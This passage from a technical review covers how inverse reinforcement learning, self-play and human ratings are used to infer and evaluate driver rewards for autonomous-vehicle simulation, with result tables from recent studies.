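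The method also needs a short list of actions, so it doesn't handle continuous steering and acceleration. Computing the expected next state exactly would require checking every combination of the other cars' actions, which is 27 for four cars and over a billion for twenty. Haynam and colleagues use the recorded next state instead, which is accurate only once the learned policies resemble the demonstrators'. They also point out that people may have biases that simulated demonstrators lack. Koev (2026) addresses part of that problem in a Delft master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, by adding a term for social impact when the demonstrations come from different kinds of driver.

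### Adversarial training on recorded junctions

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, by Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence that adversarial training can handle many cars and continuous control. One shared policy outputs acceleration and steering for every vehicle five times a second. They used drone recordings from two datasets, INTERACTION (38,255 trajectories at 11 locations) and DeepScenario (88,540 trajectories at eight locations). Each simulated vehicle received a route and drove for ten seconds.

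The table gives results on the INTERACTION test set, averaged over seven training runs. Position error is the distance from the recorded vehicle after ten seconds. The cloned policy uses the same network as the new adversarial one.

| Model | Position error | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 17.4 m | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Cloning | 10.3 m | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| – trained on DeepScenario | 15.6 m | 19.7% | 14.0% |
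| Earlier adversarial model | 9.1 m | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| – trained on DeepScenario | 14.4 m | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| New adversarial model | 8.3 m | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| – trained on DeepScenario | 12.6 m | 0.5% | 1.1% |

With the same network, adversarial training cut collisions from 14% to 0.4%, which is strong evidence for training the policy in simulation. The new model also stayed fairly safe when tested on one dataset after training on the other, though its position error rose by half. DeepScenario comes mostly from Germany, while INTERACTION also covers China and the United States.

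Much of the paper is about speed. Earlier networks recomputed the whole scene from each car's viewpoint at every step. The new network represents each car and each piece of road in its own coordinates and then computes how they relate, so it needs to process the map only once. The fastest version computed about 341,000 actions a second when running many simulations in parallel on one graphics processor, around 12 times as many as the slower of two earlier designs.

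Konstantinidis and colleagues call their method adversarial IRL, but the discriminator they describe is an ordinary classifier, without the policy's probability or the $g$ and $h$ terms. By Fu and colleagues' argument, its reward would become zero everywhere if training succeeded completely. The DeepScenario test runs an already trained policy on new roads, so it doesn't test whether the reward could train a new policy there.

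### The constant that decides how bad a crash is

Adding a constant to the reward can change what the policy learns in these simulations, although most theorems about IRL treat it as harmless. The discriminator usually classifies simulated driving correctly, so the average reward is negative, and a vehicle's run ends when it crashes or leaves the road. If a car gets −1 at every step, driving for all 50 steps gives a total reward of −50, or about −18 after discounting. Crashing at the first step gives only −1, so the policy learns to crash as soon as possible.

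Earlier work added 5 to every reward, which makes staying on the road worthwhile. But a more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, so adding 5 may no longer be enough. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the constant during training to keep the average reward at a fixed target. Applied to the earlier model, this cut the collision rate on the INTERACTION dataset from 1.4% to 0.7%, but raised the position error from 8.5 to 9.1 metres.

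The researchers tried targets from 1 to 39 and chose 33 for INTERACTION and 9 for DeepScenario, which best balanced safety against position error. Beyond those values, the cars became safer but less like the recorded ones. The simulated driver's aversion to crashing therefore depends largely on a setting that engineers tune, much like the conflict weight that Khakpour and colleagues had to choose by hand.

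### A readable reward and a trained policy

In *HAD-Gen*, Wang and colleagues fit a reward to each driving style as a weighted sum of ten features, and use neural networks only for the policy. Their results help separate the effect of the reward from that of the training. The table shows how their policy for "normal" drivers performed on unseen recordings of the same stretch of motorway.

| Training method | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
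|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no reward | 26% | 63% | 11% |
| Learned reward, recordings only | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Learned reward, other cars mostly replayed | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| Learned reward, all cars learn together | 91% | 2% | 7% |

The last three rows all use rewards from the same IRL step, but the share of cars that reached their goals ranges from 1% to 91%, depending on how the policy was trained. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure in the second row partly to the learned reward, which has no penalty for collisions or leaving the road. They don't compare the learned reward with a simple hand-made one under the same training, which would show how much inferring the reward helped.

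Because the reward is a weighted sum, its weights are open to inspection. Of the four features below, three have odd weights.

| Feature | Normal | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −1.36 | −2.86 | −4.41 |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.49 | 2.90 | 10.10 |
| Distance from lane centre | 1.38 | 1.98 | 7.46 |
| Time gap to the car ahead | −0.52 | 0.17 | −1.30 |

The time-gap weights make sense, since only cautious drivers get a positive weight for a longer gap. But taken literally, the other weights imply that all three groups dislike speed, aggressive drivers most of all, and that all three like sideways acceleration and driving away from the lane centre. One likely cause is that the smooth curves used to represent other possible drives may contain less sideways movement than real driving, so the fit rewards the extra movement. The simulated cars also drove faster than the recorded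 ones, with speeds peaking at about 40 m/s instead of 35, despite the penalty on speed.

The clustering put 7,776 vehicles in the normal group, 2,297 in the cautious group and only seven in the aggressive group. The aggressive group's large weights may therefore result from overfitting, since the model fitted ten weights to seven drivers.

### Self-play held close to human driving

If practice matters so much, researchers could skip inferring a reward and write a basic one themselves, such as a reward for reaching the destination without crashing. In *self-play*, copies of one policy learn by driving among each other. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues that drove more than 1.6 billion simulated kilometres this way. It achieved state-of-the-art results on three driving benchmarks without human data.

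Such training needs billions of steps of experience, which made it impractical in slow simulators. *GPUDrive* (2024) describes a simulator that produces over a million steps a second and loads scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. With this simulator, training cars to reach their goals in a single scene can take only minutes.

Self-play alone gives cars no reason to follow human habits. They could settle on a convention that works among themselves, such as always letting the merging car in, and then misjudge people who don't share it. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky proposed a remedy that Wang and colleagues describe as penalising deviations from a human reference policy. A standard way to write such a penalty for a single choice gives

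$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_H(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_H$ is a policy cloned from recordings, $r$ is the hand-made reward, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the car must follow people.

Suppose the cloned driver goes in 70% of merges, but going scores 1 less than waiting when the other cars rarely yield. Among those cars, the policy still goes 68% of the time with $\lambda = 10$, 46% with $\lambda = 1$, and about 2% with $\lambda = 0.2$.

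The self-play method resembles adversarial IRL. Its formula is the maximum-entropy model with a reward of $r + \lambda\log\pi_H$, and the unrestricted AIRL network also converges on the logarithm of the human policy. Both methods therefore reward a car for doing what people usually do, but the self-play method keeps the goal and the crash penalty in a separate, readable term. Its drawback is that it relies on a cloned policy, which is unreliable in situations the recordings don't cover, while an adversarial discriminator is at least trained on the situations the simulated cars get into.

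Konstantinidis and colleagues' experiments don't show which is better. One of their baselines uses the network from a self-play study, but they trained it with their own adversarial reward, so the comparison is between network designs.

Both approaches share a limitation when used to test an autonomous car, one that explicit games were meant to remove. A shared policy can learn that cars usually make room when someone accelerates into a gap, because this happens constantly in the training data, but it doesn't represent whether a particular driver did so out of courtesy or fear of a collision. If the autonomous car behaves in a way that human drivers never do, a courteous driver and a frightened one might react differently, but cars sharing one policy would all react alike in the same situation. Gruver and colleagues' driver input could represent the difference between the two drivers, but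 only if that difference had already affected how they drove in the recordings.

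## How far a recovered reward is a human preference

A learned reward used only to predict nearby cars doesn't need to describe what their drivers want, as long as the predictions are accurate. But an autonomous car that plans with the reward chooses actions that score highly under it, so a weight that came from a driver's mistake, or from the way an analyst set up the fit, affects how the car drives.

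### Different rewards, same driving

The maximum-entropy model rules out Ng and Russell's zero reward, but it still leaves one number per state undetermined. Let $h$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

This change is called *potential-based shaping*. Like the extra terms in the AIRL network, the additions do not change the predicted driving, because over a long drive from state $s_0$ they total $-h(s_0)$ whatever the driver does.

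Suppose $h$ is 5 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving into the left lane then adds 4.5 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 0.5, and leaving subtracts 5. An analyst who read this reward literally would conclude that the driver enjoys entering the left lane and dislikes being in it, even though the driver may have no preference between lanes.

Shaping can also do harm when the traffic changes. Many methods store the reward by state and action, averaged over what usually happens next. Suppose drivers make room for a car trying to enter the left lane 90% of the time. The fitted reward for each attempt then includes a bonus of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 4.05$, which later losses cancel on average. If drivers make room only 10% of the time, the later losses average 0.45, but the bonus is still 4.05. A planner using this reward would keep trying to push in,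 because each attempt gains it 3.6 on average.

Recordings of different traffic can help identify a reward, but more recordings of the same traffic don't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, under the maximum-entropy model, observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines that reward up to a constant. The earlier example of one driver on two ramps used the same idea. However, most drivers in drone recordings appear only once, so analysts have to assume that different drivers share a reward.

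Studies that use a short list of features have some protection against the left-lane bonus above, because a weighted sum of speed, acceleration and closeness has no term for the left lane. The analyst provides this protection by deciding what drivers may care about. It is incomplete, since Khakpour and colleagues' conflict weight could change a hundredfold with little effect on the fit.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what to do when no further data or assumptions are available. Many methods pick any reward that fits, with no assurance that it is the right one. Others choose the plan that does best in the worst case across those rewards, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead average over the rewards that fit. A plan's value is linear in the reward, so the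 plan that does best on average is the best plan for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

In the earlier merge, penalties of 3.8 and 23 for a conflict both fitted the recordings. Equal weighting gives an average of 13.4. If going is worth 2, a car using the lowest penalty goes unless the chance of a conflict exceeds 53%. The limit is 9% with the highest penalty and 15% with the average. If the true penalty is 23, a car using the average still goes when the chance of a conflict is between 9% and 15%, although the driver would not.

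The result also depends on which rewards are averaged and how they are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some behaviours more likely than others before any data are observed. They derive weightings without this bias and a formula for the resulting average. This is a principled way to choose when the driver's reward is unknown, but it can't identify that reward.

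### Mistakes or wishes

Suppose a driver merges 0.8 seconds ahead of the through car. The driver may be comfortable with that gap, or may want 1.5 seconds and have misjudged the distance. Both explanations predict the same driving. But an autonomous car measures distances accurately, so it would leave 0.8 seconds under the first explanation and 1.5 under the second.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how general this problem is. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. A driver who hates small gaps but always picks the worst option would also merge at 0.8 seconds. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd pairs of reward and planner are about as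 simple as the simplest pair that fits.

The mild assumption that people usually pursue what they want rules out the perverse driver. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions are necessary, but argue that they have to come from outside the observed behaviour. The maximum-entropy model assumes that worse options are less likely to be chosen, but it treats mistakes as random. If a driver consistently overestimates the size of gaps, the mistakes are not random, and the fitted reward wrongly includes a preference for small gaps.

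Economists who infer preferences make a similar assumption, that people maximise an expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will cause. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used this assumption to predict the effects of changing car taxes in Denmark. The country had long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so past data couldn't directly show what a lower tax would do. The study estimated buyers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

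If the tax changed, researchers could check the predicted purchases and revenue. The claim that people would be better off is harder to check, because it depends on the assumption that buyers chose what was good for them. A planner that copies a driver's recovered reward depends on the same assumption about the driver's choices.

Extra data can help separate a driver's mistakes from their preferences. If a dashboard display showed the driver the exact gap and the driver then started leaving 1.4 seconds, misjudgement would better explain the earlier merges. Analysts could also ask drivers how likely they thought the through car was to make room, instead of assuming that the drivers' expectations were correct. Both approaches require contact with the driver, which cameras above a road don't provide.

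### Whether drivers add up safety and progress

In a weighted sum, enough progress can make up for any loss of safety. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) compares this assumption with *satisficing*, in which a driver insists on a minimum level of safety before considering progress. It uses drone recordings of 1,667 turns at a busy intersection, 2,441 decisions about entering a roundabout and 288 decisions about waiting for pedestrians at a crosswalk.

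One of their examples is a driver waiting to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. On scales from −1 to 1, waiting has a safety of 0.5 and a progress of 0.1, and turning has a safety of −0.9 and a progress of 1. If safety has weight $w$ and progress $1-w$, waiting is the better choice when

$$0.5w + 0.1(1-w) \geq -0.9w + (1-w),$$

or when $w$ is at least 0.39. In the satisficing model, an option scores its safety value if that is no higher than the driver's threshold, and its progress value otherwise. Any threshold of −0.9 or more explains the wait.

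The table shows how often each model could explain the driver's choice for at least one value of its weight or threshold. In the first row's model, each driver responds to what the other road user did. In the second, drivers ignore what others are likely to do and consider only the best or worst that could happen.

| | Intersection | Roundabout | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, responding to others | 68% | 97% | 100% |
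| Satisficing, ignoring others | 72% | 57% | 64–67% |
| Weighted sum, either way | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score for the weighted sum is weaker evidence than it looks. When a driver chooses between waiting and going, a weighted sum can fit any choice that is better on one of the two criteria by putting all the weight on that criterion.

The estimated safety weights clustered near both ends of the scale, which Sarkar and colleagues read as a sign that drivers mostly attend to either safety or progress. The estimation method probably produces much of this pattern. When many weights fit, it returns the one that gives the driver's choice the highest score. For the waiting driver, every weight from 0.39 to 1 fits, so the method would return 1 even if that driver always weighed safety and progress equally.

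Prediction on unseen encounters is a better test. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model to estimate each driver's weight or threshold from the situation and the car's speed, then used the estimates in several game models. In every game model, the estimates predicted drivers' decisions more accurately than fixed equal weights did. Weighted sums were more accurate at the intersection and roundabout, and satisficing was more accurate at the crosswalk. Drivers are more cautious around pedestrians, so satisficing's minimum level of safety may describe their thinking better there.

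The estimated weights also differed significantly between speed groups in 72% of comparisons, and the thresholds in 42%. Where they differed, faster drivers appeared to care less about safety. This may be because drivers in a hurry both drive faster and accept more risk, or because a weighted sum describes the trade-off badly at some speeds. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, weights learned at one speed are risky to use at another.

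### What people want when they aren't driving

Even a perfect estimate of a driver's reward may be the wrong reward for that person's autonomous car. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The participants first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it, driven in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that people wouldn't recognise their own driving.

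After each ride, participants rated how much they would like the style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own. The researchers scored how defensive each style was from measurements such as following distance and turning speed. On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task.

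They also misjudged how they drove. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% identified their own style wrongly. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, but the style they believed was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant, watching a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

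The study is small, and its statistical test seems to count each person's ratings on the four tasks as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the other two, several people had driven more defensively than any other style on offer, and participants on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. The simulator also didn't move, so passengers couldn't feel hard braking. The study therefore doesn't show that every car should drive more cautiously than its owner.

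A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), supports this. Only some participants preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adapts to traffic. Only 47% clearly noticed general differences between the styles, and 50% noticed them partially, so many of the preferences may have been weak. Preferences could also change once self-driving cars are common, according to the study.

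These results undermine the case for personalising a car from recordings of its owner's driving. They matter much less when learned rewards are used to predict nearby cars, because the people in those cars are driving rather than riding.

### When the car ahead is autonomous

Most rewards for predicting nearby drivers are learned from traffic with only human drivers, and people may drive differently around autonomous cars. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He compared 264 recordings of people following Waymo's autonomous cars with 1,376 of people following human drivers. They sorted the drivers in each set into aggressive and non-aggressive groups and used IQ-Learn to learn a reward for each group.

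At 12 to 16 m/s, the recovered reward for non-aggressive drivers was highest when they followed an autonomous car at 22 to 28 metres or a human-driven one at 14 to 20 metres. The groups' average behaviour differed less.

| Group | Speed | Spacing | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive, behind autonomous car | 10.8 m/s | 21.7 m | 2.75 s |
| Non-aggressive, behind human | 9.1 m/s | 18.2 m | 2.69 s |
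| Aggressive, behind autonomous car | 9.0 m/s | 14.1 m | 2.24 s |
| Aggressive, behind human | 9.7 m/s | 12.9 m | 1.98 s |

Non-aggressive drivers stayed 3.5 metres further behind autonomous cars, but they were also going faster, and their time gap was only 0.06 seconds longer. The difference for aggressive drivers is clearer. However, Wen and colleagues grouped the two sets of drivers separately, so "aggressive" may not mean the same thing in both sets. When they fitted the intelligent driver model to each recording, the desired time gap differed significantly in both groups.

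Shaping makes the comparison of recovered rewards less reliable than the comparison of time gaps. Two fits can produce different functions $h$, which would change the spacing with the highest reward even if the drivers had the same preferences. Drivers may also have been reacting to how Waymo's cars moved, so another company's cars could produce a different result. The study gives good reason to check a driver model on traffic that includes autonomous cars, but it is weaker evidence that people's preferences change when they follow one.

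### Asking people to compare and rate plans

Researchers can also show people possible drives and ask which they prefer. The usual model of a comparison between trajectories $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ is

$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}}.$$

A model of pairwise choices is the maximum-entropy model with only two options. The analyst knows which alternatives the person considered, so there is no integral to approximate and no sampler to bias the result. The pairs can also include near misses, which ordinary recordings rarely contain.

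Each kind of feedback gives incomplete information about a person's preferences. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons reveal little about trade-offs beyond the options shown, and that ratings rank drives without showing how much better one is than another. A supervisor who stops a robot shows that its behaviour was unacceptable, but not what would have been better. Their method combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops by finding rewards that make all the feedback jointly probable.

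On standard control tasks, learning from all four kinds of feedback recovered rewards better than learning from one. But Baur and colleagues simulated the feedback, and the method assumes that every kind reflects the same reward. Basu and colleagues' participants would violate that assumption if they gave demonstrations as drivers and ratings as passengers.

The largest recent test of ratings for driving uses a Waymo dataset that Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, built from 4,021 clips of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. Trained raters scored possible plans in three steps:

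1. The rater finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision.
2. A model generates up to 64 five-second trajectories from that moment. Software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12, and the rater picks three, including at least one good one.
3. Each of the three starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Several faults together can cost more.

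A new plan gets the same score as a rated trajectory if it stays close enough to that trajectory. For a car travelling at 11 m/s or more, this means within 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and within 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres sideways after five. Outside these limits the score drops quickly. At three seconds, a plan 4.4 metres ahead of a trajectory rated perfect scores about 7.9. The lowest possible overall score is 4.

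Copying the recorded drive accurately doesn't guarantee a high rating. Across 19 systems, Xu, Lin and colleagues found only a mild relationship between distance from the recorded drive and the raters' score. One system was among the closest to the recordings but scored lower than most of the others.

The recorded drives also fall short of a perfect score, averaging 8.13 out of 10 in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own model scored 8.12 on the same clips after learning to imitate recorded driving. The gap to 10 probably overstates how much better the car could have driven, because the best rated trajectory in some clips scores only 6. Waymo's recordings mix human and autonomous driving, so 8.13 isn't a score for human drivers alone.

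Rowe and colleagues raised their model's score on a hidden test set from 7.91 to 7.99 by training it on fewer than 500 rated moments.

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) replaced the raters during training with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. For each clip, this model chose the best of 12 trajectories from a driving model that had learned by imitation. The driving model was then trained to make that trajectory more likely relative to the other 11. Its score against the human ratings rose by about 12%, more than when it was trained on the trajectory that people had rated highest in each clip. This suggests that a vision-language model can stand in for Waymo's raters, at least on average.

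Seo and Joa (2026) report in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* that the best published score on the hidden test set by October 2026 was 8.135, against 8.079 for the next best. Their system adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences its trajectory. The 8.135 is not directly comparable with the 8.13 for recorded drives because the two scores come from different clips.

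### What ratings of plans miss

Two plans that are 14 metres apart after five seconds can both get full marks if one is ahead of the rated trajectory and the other behind it. At 15 m/s, that gap is almost a second of following distance, so the score can barely reflect the differences in style that Basu and colleagues studied. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that would cause a crash can also get the same score as a reasonable manoeuvre that the raters did not include.

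Waymo also chose the criteria and the points. None of the five criteria directly measures how much a plan inconveniences other people. A plan that forces the through driver to brake loses points only if the rater considers it unsafe, illegal or otherwise at fault under the criteria. The score therefore combines raters' judgements with an engineer's view of what they should judge, and is weak evidence of whether the driving is socially compatible.

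The raters judge each plan against the recorded movements of everyone else, so the ratings have the same weakness as tests in which other cars don't react. Plans that rate well may also go wrong once the car has to act on them. When Seo and Joa ran a version of their system in a closed-loop simulator, 38 of 300 drives ended with an at-fault collision or the car leaving the road, compared with 48 for the original model. Even 38 is far more than passengers would accept.

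Comparisons can also misrepresent human preferences. *DriveCritic* (2025) collected pairs of trajectories in situations where a standard rule-based driving score often conflicts with human preferences. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and people then checked the labels, so they may have agreed with GPT-4 more often than if they had judged the pairs first. *DriveJudge* (2026) later removed the pairs without a clear preference, leaving 862. This makes the test cleaner, but the discarded pairs may include the cases where reasonable people want different things from a car.
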